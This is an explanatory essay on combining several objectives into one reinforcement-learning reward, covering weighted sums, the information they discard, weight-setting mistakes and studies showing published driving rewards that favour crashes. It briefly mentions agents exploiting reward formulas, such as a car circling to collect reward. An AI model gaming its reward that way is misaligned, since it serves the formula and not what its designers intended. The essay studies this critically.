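# What is lost when several objectives are combined into one reward before training

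## Objectives, rewards and weighted sums

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, such as a simulated city or a board game, and receives a number, the reward, for what it did. Training changes the agent so that it collects more reward over time. People specify what earns reward, and the agent learns how to behave through training, without anyone having to write down the behaviour.

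People usually want several things from an agent. The operators of a reservoir, for example, want electricity from the dam, water for the fields and no floods. Each of these is an objective, meaning something people want from the agent's behaviour and can score. Most training methods accept only a single number, so designers commonly combine all the important objectives into one reward before the agent starts to learn, as *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2021) describes. The agent can learn from that number, but the number does not show how much of each objective the agent achieved, or how much of one objective its designers would give up for more of another.

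### Agent, policy and reward

An agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) defines a policy as a mapping from states to actions, so it specifies what the agent does in each situation. During training, the agent repeatedly observes its situation, acts, and then observes the next situation and receives a reward. A learning algorithm uses many such steps to adjust the policy so that actions that led to high reward become more likely. The aim is high reward over the long run. For example, a vehicle that brakes for a pedestrian loses a little time but avoids a collision that would have reduced its total reward far more.

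Designers have to turn what they want into numbers. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) gives a simple example in which an agent in a maze receives a reward of −1 for every time step, so it earns the highest total reward by taking the shortest way out. The reward hypothesis is the assumption that designers can express any goal through one such number. According to *LEMUR* (2026), a paper on learning several rewards at once, a growing body of work contests this assumption.

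### Vector rewards and weights

A vector reward keeps one number for each objective. A delivery vehicle with a vector reward would receive two numbers after a trip, one for speed and one for safety. Scalarisation turns such a vector into a single number, and the usual way to do it is a weighted sum:

R = w × speed + (1 − w) × safety

Here R is the reward, w is the weight on speed, a number between 0 and 1, and 1 − w is the weight on safety. Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues (2014), in *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making*, define a weight as the amount that one unit of an objective contributes to the total. They compare weights to prices. A mine that yields several minerals has a single value in money only once someone knows the price per kilo of each. Until then, its yield is a list of quantities.

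By convention, the weights are positive and add up to 1, though much software doesn't follow this. The weights affect the ranking of outcomes only through their ratios, so multiplying every weight by the same positive number leaves the ranking unchanged.

Suppose a delivery company's vehicle can make a trip in three ways. The company scores each trip from 0 to 10 on both speed and safety, written as (speed, safety). Trip A is fast and careless at (9, 3), trip B is slow and careful at (3, 9), and trip C is halfway between them at (6, 6).

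| Trip | Speed | Safety | Reward with w = 0.5 | Reward with w = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 3 | 6.0 | 7.2 |
| B | 3 | 9 | 6.0 | 4.8 |
| C | 6 | 6 | 6.0 | 6.0 |

With equal weights, all three trips earn a reward of 6, so the reward does not lead the learning algorithm to favour any of them. If the company raises w to 0.7, trip A earns the highest reward and training pushes the policy towards fast and careless driving, even though the trips and their scores on each objective have not changed.

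Weighted sums are common partly because designers can apply the weights before or after adding up the scores and get the same total. Suppose the vehicle makes trip A in the morning and trip B in the afternoon, with w at 0.7. It earns 7.2 and then 4.8, or 12 for the day. Adding up the scores first gives (12, 12), and applying the weights to those totals gives 0.7 × 12 + 0.3 × 12, which is also 12. Roijers and colleagues show that this holds for any sequence of rewards, so designers can apply the weights at every step and use the result as the reward for an ordinary learning algorithm. Other ways of combining scores lack this property. If the reward were the lower of the two scores, trips A and B would earn 3 each, or 6 together, while the lower of the day's two totals is 12.

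### What happens before training begins

For the delivery vehicle the order of events is as follows.

1. People choose the objectives. The company picks speed and safety. If it leaves out noise, then noise has no effect on the reward.
2. They decide how to score each objective, for instance speed from the delivery time and safety from hard braking and near misses.
3. They choose the weights.
4. They write the sum into the software, which from then on computes one total for every trip.
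5. Training begins.

Much of the technical literature starts at the fifth step. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, observes that engineers typically take the objective as given and ask how to compute and deploy the best policy for it. But the third step involves a judgment that no algorithm supplies. *Key Considerations for the Responsible Development and Fielding of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), a set of recommendations, uses the same pair of objectives as an example. More weight on speed of travel may mean less on safety, and some person or organisation has to decide how to balance them.

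*DeliveryGym* (Kang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) closely follows this order in training a model that handles images and text to work courier shifts in simulated cities. The reward for a shift was the courier's net earnings, minus one weight times the number of red lights it ran, minus another weight times the number of obstacles it hit. With both weights set to zero, the trained courier ran 1.8 red lights and hit 2.8 obstacles per shift. Training with the penalties on cut red-light violations by 62% and collisions by 54%.

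The courier with the penalties also earned 14% more than the one trained on earnings alone, even though the researchers excluded the penalties when they measured income. They attribute this to the time and resources a courier saves for later orders by avoiding accidents. So two objectives need not conflict, and giving weight to safety does not always make the courier slower. The exchange between objectives matters when the agent can have more of one only by accepting less of the other, as with trips A, B and C.

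The Farama Foundation, a nonprofit that maintains open-source tools for reinforcement learning, publishes the code of a highway driving simulator. One function scores speed, lane position and collisions separately, each under its own name. A second function multiplies each score by its weight, adds the results, rescales the sum to lie between 0 and 1, and sets it to zero if the car has left the road. The default weights, listed in the *Highway* documentation, are 0.4 for high speed, 0.1 for the right-hand lane and −1 for a collision. A car that drives in the rightmost lane at 25 metres per second, halfway up the simulator's scoring range for speed, therefore earns 0.2 for speed and 0.1 for its lane. The sum is 0.3, or about 0.87 after rescaling, and the learning algorithm receives this number instead of the separate scores.

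Once the scores are combined into a total, the learning algorithm has only the total to work with. In *Reward Machines*, Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020) describe the reward function as usually being a black box to the agent. People program the function, and the agent can get the reward for its current situation from it but cannot see the structure the programmer had in mind. They see little reason to hide that structure, and propose giving it to the agent so that the agent can learn faster.

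An agent trained on a combined reward can still observe speed and danger. The delivery vehicle observes the road, the traffic around it and its own speed. The courier in the experiment by Kang and colleagues had a street view, a route map and a record of its time, energy and money. Such an agent can learn from experience that collisions tend to go with low rewards; otherwise the penalties could not have changed its driving. But it does not receive a breakdown of the reward. After a trip with a reward of 6, it cannot tell from that number how much came from speed and how much from safety.

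The separate scores can still be recorded when they are combined into one reward. After each action, Gymnasium, a standard interface between environments and learning algorithms, returns items including an observation, a reward and a diagnostic record called "info". According to the Farama Foundation's *Env* documentation, that record may contain the individual terms that make up the total reward. The sidewalk-driving simulator described in MetaUrban's *Reward, Cost, Termination, and Step Information* has separate entries there for lane keeping, heading and steering. Engineers can read these entries, but standard learning algorithms do not train on them. Designers who want the agent to learn from the separate numbers can use a sister library, the Farama Foundation's *MO-Gymnasium*, which returns a vector reward instead of a single number. It also offers an optional component that turns the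 vector back into a weighted sum.

An agent trained on a single combined reward cannot explain its decisions in terms of the separate objectives. Hayes and colleagues imagine a robot that has knocked over a vase and an owner who asks why it did not swerve. If the robot learned from a single total, it could explain only that swerving would have lowered the expected reward by, say, 3.451. If it had kept the objectives separate, it could explain that swerving would have saved the vase but raised the chance of bumping into the dog by 0.5%. The owner could then dispute that estimate, or accept it and argue that saving the vase was worth such a small risk to the dog.

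People often repeat the process of setting weights and then training. Hayes and colleagues describe a workflow in which designers train an agent, watch what it does, and, if they dislike the result, change the reward and train again. The developers of a robotic guide dog set their weights in roughly this way. According to *Milo, a Fully Autonomous Indoor/Outdoor Robotic Guide Dog* (2026), they chose the values empirically, by how well the robot kept moving forward in simulation while avoiding collisions. Each round of training still uses weights that people fixed beforehand. In some systems, nobody writes the sum at all, because a model learns the reward from people's comparisons of outputs. Those people weigh the objectives when they judge which output is better.

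### Two meanings of "trade-off"

People use the word "trade-off" for two different things here, and the difference matters for everything that follows.

The mix of objectives in an outcome doesn't depend on the weights the company chooses. Trip A is fast but not very safe, so its score pair is (9, 3), with 9 for speed and 3 for safety, whatever the weights are.

The other is the exchange rate, which is how much of one objective makes up for losing one unit of another. One extra point of speed makes up for one lost point of safety when w is 0.5, and for about 2.3 lost points (0.7 ÷ 0.3) when w is 0.7. The reward formula sets this rate, which is the same for every trip.

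People can agree on how an option scores on each objective but disagree about the exchange rate between the objectives. Two managers may both accept that trip A deserves (9, 3), while one thinks it a good trip and the other thinks it reckless. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) models this kind of disagreement: several experts face the same environment and measured features, but each has private weights and so arrives at a different best policy. *Multi-objective Influence Diagrams* (2012) notes that once someone fixes a precise exchange rate, the two objectives behave as one.

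The exchange rate depends on the scales of the scores as well as the weights. If the company scored speed out of 100 instead of 10 and left w at 0.5, one of the old points of speed would make up for ten points of safety. The courier experiment has a less obvious case, because net earnings there already include the cost of hospital recovery after an accident. The penalty for hitting an obstacle is added to this cost, which the courier sometimes pays anyway, so someone who read only the penalty weights would underestimate how much collisions lower the reward.

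No one can work out the score pair or the exchange rate from the delivery vehicle's reward of 6 alone. This raises three questions. The first is what exactly the sum discards, and when that matters. The second is who set the exchange rate, knowingly or not, and how. The third is how much of the score pair and the rate anyone can recover after training, and from what evidence.

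## Why different trade-offs give the same total

With equal weights, trips A, B and C all earn a reward of 6, although one is reckless, one is slow and one is in between. Whatever the weights, many different pairs of scores give the same total, and someone who doesn't know the weights has even more possibilities to consider.

### Lines of equal total

Every possible trip can be plotted as a point on a square chart, with the speed score along the bottom and the safety score up the side. When w is 0.5, a trip earns a reward of 6 whenever its speed and safety scores add up to 12. These points form a straight line from (2, 10) at the top edge to (10, 2) at the right edge. Trips A, B and C are on this line, as are six other pairs of whole-number scores.

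For any weight below 1, solving the reward formula for safety gives

safety = R / (1 − w) − [w / (1 − w)] × speed

All trips that earn a fixed reward R lie on a straight line with slope −w/(1 − w). The slope is the exchange rate between speed and safety, which is −1 when w is 0.5 and about −2.33 when w is 0.7. With w at 0.7, trip A at (9, 3) earns 7.2, and so does a trip at (6, 10), which has three points less speed and seven points more safety.

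A higher R moves the line up and to the right without tilting it, and training pushes the policy towards higher lines. Moving along a line changes the mix of speed and safety but not the reward.

The line also runs through trips that the company might refuse at any speed, such as (10, 2). *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (2026) raises the same problem for language models, where a gain in helpfulness can offset the violation of a safety requirement that should be non-negotiable. According to *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* (2026), most studies that train language models on several objectives reduce them to a single number.

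Adding up rewards over time merges outcomes in a similar way. By default, ordinary reinforcement learning applies the formula at every step and then adds up the results. *It's a matter of timescale* (2026) points out that this treats each step as a separate trade-off. Two trips at (6, 6) earn a total of 12 for the day, the same as one excellent trip at (10, 10) and one terrible trip at (2, 2).

So far the weight has been known. Someone who sees only the reward has to consider other weights too. A trip at (9, 5) with w at 0.25 earns 0.25 × 9 + 0.75 × 5, which is 6 again. The same reward can therefore come from trip A under equal weights, or from a safer trip under a formula that gives safety three times the weight of speed. Whenever one score is above 6 and the other below it, exactly one weight produces a total of 6:

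w = (6 − safety) / (speed − safety)

For (10, 0) that weight is 0.6, and for (7, 1) it is about 0.83. For (6, 6) every weight works.

A reward of 6 still rules out some trips, because a weighted average always lies between the two scores. For example, no weight gives (8, 7) or (5, 2) a reward of 6. Of the 121 pairs of whole-number scores, 49 remain possible if the weight is unknown, compared with nine if it is known to be 0.5.

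### How much information the sum discards

Information theory offers a way to measure this loss. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. The entropy of an uncertain quantity is the average number of bits someone gains by learning its value. Baez, Fritz and Leinster (2011), in *A Characterization of Entropy in Terms of Information Loss*, define the information that a function loses as the entropy of its input minus the entropy of its output. They prove that, apart from the choice of unit, only this measure meets three conditions:

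- The losses from successive stages add up.
- If a coin flip decides between two processes, the overall loss is the average of their losses, weighted by the coin's probabilities.
- A slight change to a process changes the loss only slightly.

Suppose that both scores are whole numbers from 0 to 10, that every score is equally likely, and that the speed score gives no clue to the safety score. There are then 11 × 11 = 121 equally likely pairs, and the entropy of the pair is

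log₂ 121 ≈ 6.92 bits

With equal weights, the total can take 21 values: 0, 0.5, 1 and so on up to 10. These are not equally likely, because only one pair gives a total of 0 while eleven pairs give a total of 5. If n pairs give a certain total, its probability is n/121. The entropy of the total is therefore

−Σ (n/121) × log₂(n/121) ≈ 4.17 bits

The sum runs over the 21 totals, and n rises from 1 to 11 and falls back to 1. The loss is 6.92 − 4.17 = 2.75 bits, or about 40% of the information in the pair.

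This is an average over all the totals. A total of 6 leaves nine equally likely pairs, so the missing information is log₂ 9, or about 3.17 bits. A total of 10 leaves only (10, 10), so no information is missing.

The share of information lost grows as the scores become finer. If the company scored trips to a tenth of a point, the loss would be about 45%. Geiger and Kubin (2013) show in *Information Measures for Deterministic Input-Output Systems* that adding two scores loses half of the information when the scores vary continuously and independently. They also give an example in which one quantity always cancels the other, so the sum never changes and all of the information is lost.

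If every trip the delivery vehicle could make lay on the line through A, B and C, equal weights would always give a reward of 6. With w at 0.7, the reward would be 3.6 + 0.4 × speed, so every trip would have a different total and the sum would lose no information. The loss therefore depends on which trips the vehicle can make as well as on the formula.

Information losses add up and are never negative, so no later processing of the total can recover what the sum discarded. Some processing discards more. For example, the highway simulator gives a car zero reward whenever it is off the road, so all off-road outcomes end up with the same reward.

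### A weight that gives every pair its own total

The number of bits lost is a poor guide to what a learner misses, because a tiny change in the weight can greatly change the number of different totals. When w is 0.7, the 121 pairs have 89 different totals and the loss is 0.53 bits. Raising w to 0.71 makes all 121 totals different and reduces the loss to zero. But the exchange rate rises only from 2.33 to 2.45 points of safety per point of speed, and the two rewards would usually favour much the same driving.

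An irrational weight, meaning one that is not a ratio of whole numbers, makes for a harder test of the claim that a sum hides the mix. Suppose the reward is

speed + √2 × safety

Adding √2 times the safety score to the speed score is equivalent to setting w at about 0.41, apart from a change of scale. If two whole-number pairs had the same total but different safety scores, √2 would equal the difference in speed divided by the difference in safety, ignoring the sign. This is impossible because √2 is not a ratio of whole numbers. Pairs with the same total must therefore have the same safety score, and so the same speed score, which means no two different pairs share a total.

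*How Powerful are Graph Neural Networks?* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2018) applies the same argument to models that process networks of linked points, such as the atoms in a molecule. These models add a point's own features to those of its neighbours. The paper proves that, with a suitable encoding of the features, an irrational weight on the point's own features gives every combination a different sum.

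Someone who knows the formula and that the scores are whole numbers can therefore recover both scores from the total. A total of about 14.485 can come only from (6, 6). But the total must be precise, because different scores can give nearly the same total. A trip at (7, 0) earns 7 and a trip at (0, 5) earns about 7.07. If the company scored to a tenth of a point, (9.9, 0) and (0, 7) would earn totals only about 0.0005 apart.

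If the scores can take any value, decoding fails, since (6, 6) and roughly (7.41, 5) then have the same total. No formula without sudden jumps would solve this. *Universal Approximation of Functions on Sets* (Wagstaff, Fuchs and colleagues, 2021) relies on a known theorem that any continuous function from several freely varying numbers to fewer numbers gives some different inputs the same output. Wagstaff and colleagues also warn that decoding schemes that work in theory can need more precision than any real hardware has.

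None of this helps a learner that only maximizes the total. A standard learning algorithm never looks up the pair behind a reward of 7.07. It responds to the size of the number, and 7.07 is only 1% more than 7, although one trip scored nothing for safety and the other nothing for speed. The lines of equal total still exist, with a slope of about −0.71, but no two whole-number pairs lie on the same line.

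### What is missing from the total

A bit count also does not distinguish between kinds of missing information. For trip A with equal weights, the reward of 6 omits at least four things.

| Missing from the total | Example | Can the agent observe it? |
|---|---|---|
| What happened | The vehicle sped and braked hard twice | Mostly, through its sensors |
| Which objective earned the reward | 4.5 points came from speed and 1.5 from safety | Not from the reward alone |
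| The exchange rate | One point of speed makes up for one of safety | Not directly |
| The reasons for that rate | The company expected quiet streets | No |

The agent's view of what happened depends on its sensors. If the company scores near misses from a street camera that the vehicle cannot access, part of what determined the reward is also hidden from the agent.

A trip's scores also don't show which objective contributed more to its reward, because that depends on the weights too. The trip at (9, 5) scored higher on speed than on safety, but with w at 0.25, speed contributed 2.25 points to its reward and safety contributed 3.75.

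The exchange rate between objectives does not appear in any single reward. An agent, or a person studying the agent, may be able to estimate the rate from many trips or choices, under conditions described in a later section.

The reasons behind the rate are the hardest to recover, and keeping the scores separate does not preserve them either. *Contextual Multi-Objective Optimization* (2026) proves that if two options have the same scores in two different situations, a fixed rule that sees only the scores must rank them the same way both times. Suppose trip A scores (9, 3) and trip C scores (6, 6), both on an empty industrial road and outside a school. The company might prefer A on the industrial road and C outside the school, but no fixed formula applied to those scores can produce both rankings. A manager who knew that the company had chosen its weights for quiet streets would see that they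 do not apply outside the school.

### When the loss does no harm

The company loses nothing by using a single reward, however, if it has only one decision to make and w = 0.7 correctly expresses what it wants. Two trips with the same total are then equally good by the company's own standard, so it doesn't need to tell them apart. The best trip is the one with the highest total, which is trip A with 7.2. Learning that trip A's scores are (9, 3) could not change the decision, because the formula already takes both scores into account.

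The argument also covers whole policies, since weighted sums add up consistently over time. Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) dispute a similar position in *Scalar reward is not enough*. They were answering a paper by Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton, which held that maximising reward is enough to produce intelligence and that a single reward can represent weighted combinations of objectives. For a fixed choice with correct weights, the argument seems right.

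Keeping the objectives separate may help an algorithm find the best policy. Many algorithms estimate an action's advantage, meaning how much better it turned out than expected. An action that does two points better than expected on speed and two points worse on safety has an advantage of zero under equal weights. Ambadkar, Panda and colleagues (2026) found in *Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* that combining the objectives before the learning update shrank the total advantage signal by 60–65% in their experiments.

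That figure measures cancellation, which is not in itself a mistake, since a company that weights its objectives equally should be indifferent to such an action. Their algorithm does better because it first limits how strongly each objective can change the policy in a single update, and then applies the weights to combine them. On standard benchmarks, it found better and more varied sets of policies than earlier methods did. Keeping the scores separate can thus improve the search without changing which policy is best for a given set of weights.

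### When the discarded part matters again

The reply assumes that the weights stay the same. Roijers and colleagues describe a public transport system that has to limit both commuters' delays and pollution. Its operator can express both in money, but the cost of pollution depends on the price of tradable credits. That price changes constantly, so a plan based on an earlier price may no longer be the right one.

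Suppose the delivery company has kept only its old rewards and raises w from 0.5 to 0.7. A trip with an old reward of 6 could have a new reward anywhere from 4.4 to 7.6, depending on which two scores produced the 6. If the company had also kept those scores, it could calculate the new reward exactly.

Vamplew and colleagues argue that an agent trained only on the combined reward has no basis for adapting when that reward changes significantly. It can retrain on the new reward, but that takes time. An agent that has learned about each objective separately can adjust almost immediately.

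The weights may also have been wrong, and nobody can tell this from the reward alone because it was calculated with those same weights. If the company should have set w at 0.3, trip B was worth 7.2 and trip A only 4.8, but the records show 6 for both. A rising reward during training shows only that the agent is getting better at what the formula measures.

Hayes and colleagues give an engineering example in which a controller had to engage a clutch both quickly and smoothly. The first study used a single reward that covered both aims and got acceptable results. A later study compared several ways of combining the aims and found that some produced better policies, though nothing in the first study's results had shown that better ones were possible.

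The discarded part also helps explain why the agent acted as it did. A single figure, such as the 3.451 from the robot that broke a vase, can result from either of two faults. The robot may have overestimated the risk to the dog, or estimated it correctly but given it too much weight. A 5% risk with a penalty of 100 points lowers the expected reward by 5, and so does a 0.5% risk with a penalty of 1,000.

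The two faults need different repairs. In the review process that Vamplew and colleagues propose, a wrong estimate requires more training, while a wrong weighting requires choosing a different policy from those the agent has already learned. If the designers left out an objective, they have to change the system itself. The total alone is not enough to tell which repair is needed.

Separate scores are not enough on their own, however. Sukkerd, Simmons and Garlan (2020), in *Tradeoff-Focused Contrastive Explanation for MDP Planning*, tested this with a simulated robot delivering packages in a building. They told 99 participants the price of each second of travel, each collision and each intrusion into a private area, then asked whether the robot's route was the best available at those prices. In half the cases, the robot had planned its route with different priorities.

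Every participant saw the route's expected time, collisions and intrusiveness. About half also saw one to three alternative routes, with an explanation of each one's gains and losses. Their odds of answering correctly were 3.8 times as high as those of the other participants. When the robot's priorities did not match the participant's, the study's estimates imply that a typical participant answered correctly about 44% of the time without the alternatives and about 75% of the time with them. Participants were about as confident when the priorities differed as when they matched, so those who missed the mismatch had little sense that anything was wrong.

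## How designers settle the trade-off when they write the reward

The researchers told participants in the delivery-robot experiment how much each second, collision and intrusion counted. A company that writes its own reward has to decide this itself. It does so when it picks the weights and the scales of the scores, often without thinking of either choice as setting a trade-off.

### A weight is not a measure of importance

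Suppose the delivery company decides that speed and safety matter equally and sets w at 0.5. An engineer then finds a scale of 0 to 10 too coarse for safety and changes it to 0 to 100, but leaves w at 0.5.

| Trip | Safety out of 10, w = 0.5 | Safety out of 100, w = 0.5 | Safety out of 100, w = 10/11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6.0 | 19.5 | 10.9 |
| B | 6.0 | 46.5 | 10.9 |
| C | 6.0 | 33.0 | 10.9 |

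The new scale multiplies the influence of safety by ten, so the slow, careful trip B now earns more than twice as much as trip A. To make the three trips equal again, the engineer would have to raise w to 10/11, or about 0.91. One point of speed would then still make up for one point on the old safety scale, but someone who read the weight as a measure of importance would wrongly conclude that the company cares ten times as much about speed as about safety.

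Decision analysts, who help organisations with several objectives choose between options, have long warned against treating an objective's weight as a measure of its importance. They call the exchange rate between objectives a value trade-off. *Common Mistakes in Making Value Trade-Offs* (Keeney, 2002) identifies 12 mistakes that people often make when setting one.

An objective's weight should also depend on how much the available options differ on it. The British government's guide *Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases*, updated in 2024, gives the example of a family buying a car. Safety is important to them, but it should have little weight in their choice if all the cars on their list are about equally safe. The guide therefore recommends swing weights. The people deciding look at the gap between the worst and best option on each objective, give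 the gap that matters most to them a weight of 100, and weight the other gaps relative to it.

In their 1976 textbook *Decisions with Multiple Objectives*, Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa similarly ask people to imagine every objective at its worst level and choose which ones they would rather raise to the best. Suppose the company's trips range from 3 to 9 on both speed and safety, and a manager values the full improvement in speed half as much as the full improvement in safety. The weights are then 50 for speed and 100 for safety, so w is one third and one point of safety makes up for two points of speed.

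Suppose better brakes raise the worst safety score from 3 to 7, and an engineer rescales each objective so that the worst available trip scores 0 and the best scores 1. Safety scores now span two points instead of six, so safety's weight should fall from 100 to about 33, and w should rise from one third to 0.6. If the engineer left w unchanged, one point on the original safety scale would make up for six points of speed, three times what the manager wanted.

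People find it hard to account for the range of outcomes when they set weights. In two experiments, Fischer (1995) found that people who weighted objectives directly by importance did not adjust the weights to the range of outcomes, although they should have. Parnell and Trainor (2009), in *Using the Swing Weight Matrix to Weight Multiple Objectives*, report that their students at the US Military Academy said they understood swing weights but went back to importance for measures they thought they knew well.

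### What a sum of scores assumes

Even careful questions about weights help only if a sum can represent what the person wants. Keeney and Raiffa worked with the additive value function, which has the form

value = λ₁ × v₁(speed) + λ₂ × v₂(safety) + λ₃ × v₃(noise)

Each v converts a score into a value between 0 for the worst level and 1 for the best, and the weights λ add up to 1. *On (Measurable) Multiattribute Value Functions* (Smith and Dyer, 2021) restates the main result that, with three or more objectives, such a function exists only if the rate at which a person trades some objectives against each other doesn't depend on the level of the rest. A manager who would give up safety for speed on a noisy trip but not on a quiet one breaks this condition.

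With only speed and safety, there is no third objective to hold fixed, so a different condition applies, called corresponding trade-offs. The exchange rate between speed and safety may vary from trip to trip, but only in a regular pattern. Suppose that on fast trips, the manager would give up three points of speed for a point of safety when the trip is dangerous, but only one when it is safe. Then the rate on slow trips must also be three times as high when they are dangerous as when they are safe.

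The weighted sums in most rewards assume more than this, because they apply one exchange rate everywhere. An extra point of speed is worth the same whether it raises the score from 1 to 2 or from 9 to 10. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) gives an example of the problem. If a self-driving taxi earns reward in proportion to the share of the route it completes, a taxi that always drops its passengers halfway earns the same average reward as one that completes half its trips and cancels the others. Knox and colleagues would much prefer the second taxi for their own commutes.

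Scoring each objective separately and adding the scores also assumes that the scores are on a scale where adding them makes sense. Smith and Dyer imagine a person who values a life by multiplying its quality by the square root of its length and by a term for consumption. If an analyst asks this person which quality lies halfway between 0.2 and 1, the natural answer is 0.6. But an additive function that ranks lives as this person does must put the halfway point at about 0.45, because the product becomes a sum only after taking logarithms. A sum built on the answer of 0.6 can rank lives in the wrong order.

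The natural answer fails because this person values better health more when life is longer. Driving has similar interactions, since an extra metre between a vehicle and a cyclist matters more at 50 kilometres per hour than at walking pace. A designer who scores clearance without regard to speed may therefore get the ranking wrong whatever the weights. According to Smith and Dyer, almost nobody asks the more careful questions that would avoid the problem, because people would find them very hard to answer.

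### Rewards that favour a crash

In a 2023 paper in *Artificial Intelligence*, Knox and colleagues examined how researchers had settled this trade-off for self-driving cars. They surveyed 19 papers that used reinforcement learning for driving and studied ten closely, writing to the researchers for details the papers left out. One of the ten used a task in which collisions seemed impossible, which left nine rewards to test.

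Knox and colleagues' simplest test compares a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with one that stays parked. They presume that any appropriate group of people would prefer the parked car, but seven of the nine rewards gave a higher total to the crash.

Most of those seven penalised collisions, but too lightly compared with what the car earned for moving. In one task, a car on a roundabout earned about 4.9 points every tenth of a second at the best speed. It lost 10 points for a collision and 1 for leaving its lane, so less than a quarter of a second of driving offset both penalties. Knox and colleagues estimate that the crashing car gained about 600 points in total and the parked car lost 50.

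Another reward gave one point for every metre of progress and multiplied collision damage, on a scale from 0 to 1, by −0.00002. The penalty for wrecking the car completely therefore equalled the reward for advancing a fiftieth of a millimetre, though the car could lose up to 2 more points by straying into another lane. Such a small factor might be reasonable if damage could reach many thousands of units, but it has almost no effect on this scale.

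### The crash rate that a penalty accepts

A reward can rank a parked car above a certain crash and still accept a great deal of risk. To measure how much, Knox and colleagues calculate an indifference point, the probability of success at which setting out is worth exactly as much as staying parked. If G is the total reward for an outcome and p the probability of success, then at that point

G(parked) = p × G(success) + (1 − p) × G(crash)

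Solving for p gives

p = [G(parked) − G(crash)] / [G(success) − G(crash)]

Suppose the delivery company's vehicle earns 0 for staying parked, 10 for a successful trip and −100 for a trip that ends in a crash. Then

p = (0 + 100) / (10 + 100) = 10/11

At this point the vehicle completes ten trips for every crash. If a trip is 10 kilometres long and crashes happen halfway, it covers 10 × 10 + 5 = 105 kilometres per collision. The general formula is

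kilometres per collision = [p / (1 − p) + 0.5] × length of a trip

With this reward, a vehicle that crashes once every 110 kilometres earns more by driving than by staying parked. The person who set the crash penalty at −100 probably never considered whether one crash per 105 kilometres was acceptable. The penalty may look severe because it is ten times as large as the reward for a delivery.

The accepted collision rate can also change while the penalty stays the same. If the company doubles the reward for a successful trip to 20, perhaps to make the vehicle learn faster, the rate rises to one collision every 55 kilometres. If it keeps the original rewards but uses them for 1-kilometre trips, the rate is one collision every 10.5 kilometres.

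These figures do not predict how often the vehicle will crash, because it earns more by driving more safely whenever it can do so without doing worse on its other objectives. When safety does conflict with those objectives, the figures determine how much crash risk is worth taking to maximize reward. Suppose the company adds a bonus of 2 points for arriving early, and the vehicle can earn it only by speeding. A slow trip never crashes and earns 10 points. A fast trip earns 12 if it succeeds and −100 if it crashes, so speeding earns more on average as long as fewer than one fast trip in 56 ends in a crash.

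Two of the nine published rewards ranked the parked car above the crash. For each, Knox and colleagues calculated the indifference point, the collision rate at which driving scored the same as staying parked. It was one collision every 0.11 kilometres for the reward for crossing intersections and one every 1.02 kilometres for the reward for driving through crowds. The crowd reward's formula deducted about 2,300 points for a crash at the car's average speed. But its trips were only 40 metres long, and a car that stayed still until time ran out lost 120 points, compared with about 31 for one that completed its trip. About 25 completed trips, or one kilometre of driving, were therefore enough to make up for a crash.

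To estimate how often a drunk teenager crashes, Knox and colleagues took the rate of police-reported collisions among American drivers aged 16 and 17, the age group that crashes most often per kilometre. They multiplied it by 37, an estimate of the added risk from driving while legally drunk. Even the strictest of the nine rewards scored driving above parking for a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as that.

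The comparison is rough. Police reports leave out many minor bumps that a simulator may count as collisions. Knox and colleagues had to assume the length of some trips, and they gave later rewards full weight, although the learning algorithms in nearly all the papers gave them less. They expect other reasonable assumptions would not change the overall result, which seems right given how large the gaps are. The task in one of the nine papers was a racing video game, and Knox and colleagues say real-world safety standards should not apply to it.

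A more serious objection is that these rewards may have been lenient for a good reason. A car that has barely started to learn crashes constantly. If the penalty for crashing is heavy, the algorithm may correctly learn that such a car earns more reward by not driving, and the car then never drives enough to improve.

Knox and colleagues reply that designers can start from a policy that already drives fairly well. They can also begin training with a small collision penalty and raise it as the car improves, until it reaches the value they want. The penalty a learner can tolerate depends on how well it currently drives, but the acceptable risk to other people does not. If designers keep the penalty fixed at a level an untrained car can tolerate, the finished car will have been trained with a smaller penalty than they want.

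### Tuning by trial and error

Eight of the research teams told Knox and colleagues how they had designed their rewards. All eight had written a weighted sum and adjusted its weights or objectives by trial and error until they were satisfied with the trained car.

Tuning the weights by trial and error catches obvious failures, such as a car that drives in circles to collect reward. But the resulting weights depend on the learning algorithm, the test roads and how long the team trained each version. Knox and colleagues suspect that teams usually train the final version for longer than the trial versions, so the car may find ways of earning reward that nobody saw during tuning. If the test roads had few pedestrians, the team may not have noticed that the penalty for endangering them was too small.

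They accept trial and error in two situations. Designers may tune temporary rewards meant only to help the agent learn. They may also revise the reward when watching the agent has taught them something about what they want. The company might see its vehicle pass close to cyclists, realise it had never considered this, and add an objective. That differs from lowering a collision penalty to get the vehicle to leave the depot.

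Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024), in *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, found that most of the driving papers they reviewed simply added up the terms for safety, progress, comfort and traffic rules, while others tuned weights by hand. They criticise the plain sum for giving safety the same weight as progress. The written weights are equal, but the trade-off also depends on the size of each term. If a crash counts as −10 and a metre of progress as 1, ten metres of progress make up for a crash.

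A year later, the same group proposed a more orderly method in *Balancing Progress and Safety* (Abouelazm, Michel and colleagues, 2025). It puts the objectives on scales of the same size, so that their weights can be compared, and ranks most of them by priority. Each step down the ranking multiplies the weight by the same factor below 1. The method also scores risky situations before any collision happens. It doesn't penalise a car for running out of time, because that penalty could give the car a higher reward for crashing into an obstacle than for waiting behind it. In simulated intersections without traffic lights, cars trained this way had 21% fewer collisions on average than cars trained on the comparison rewards.

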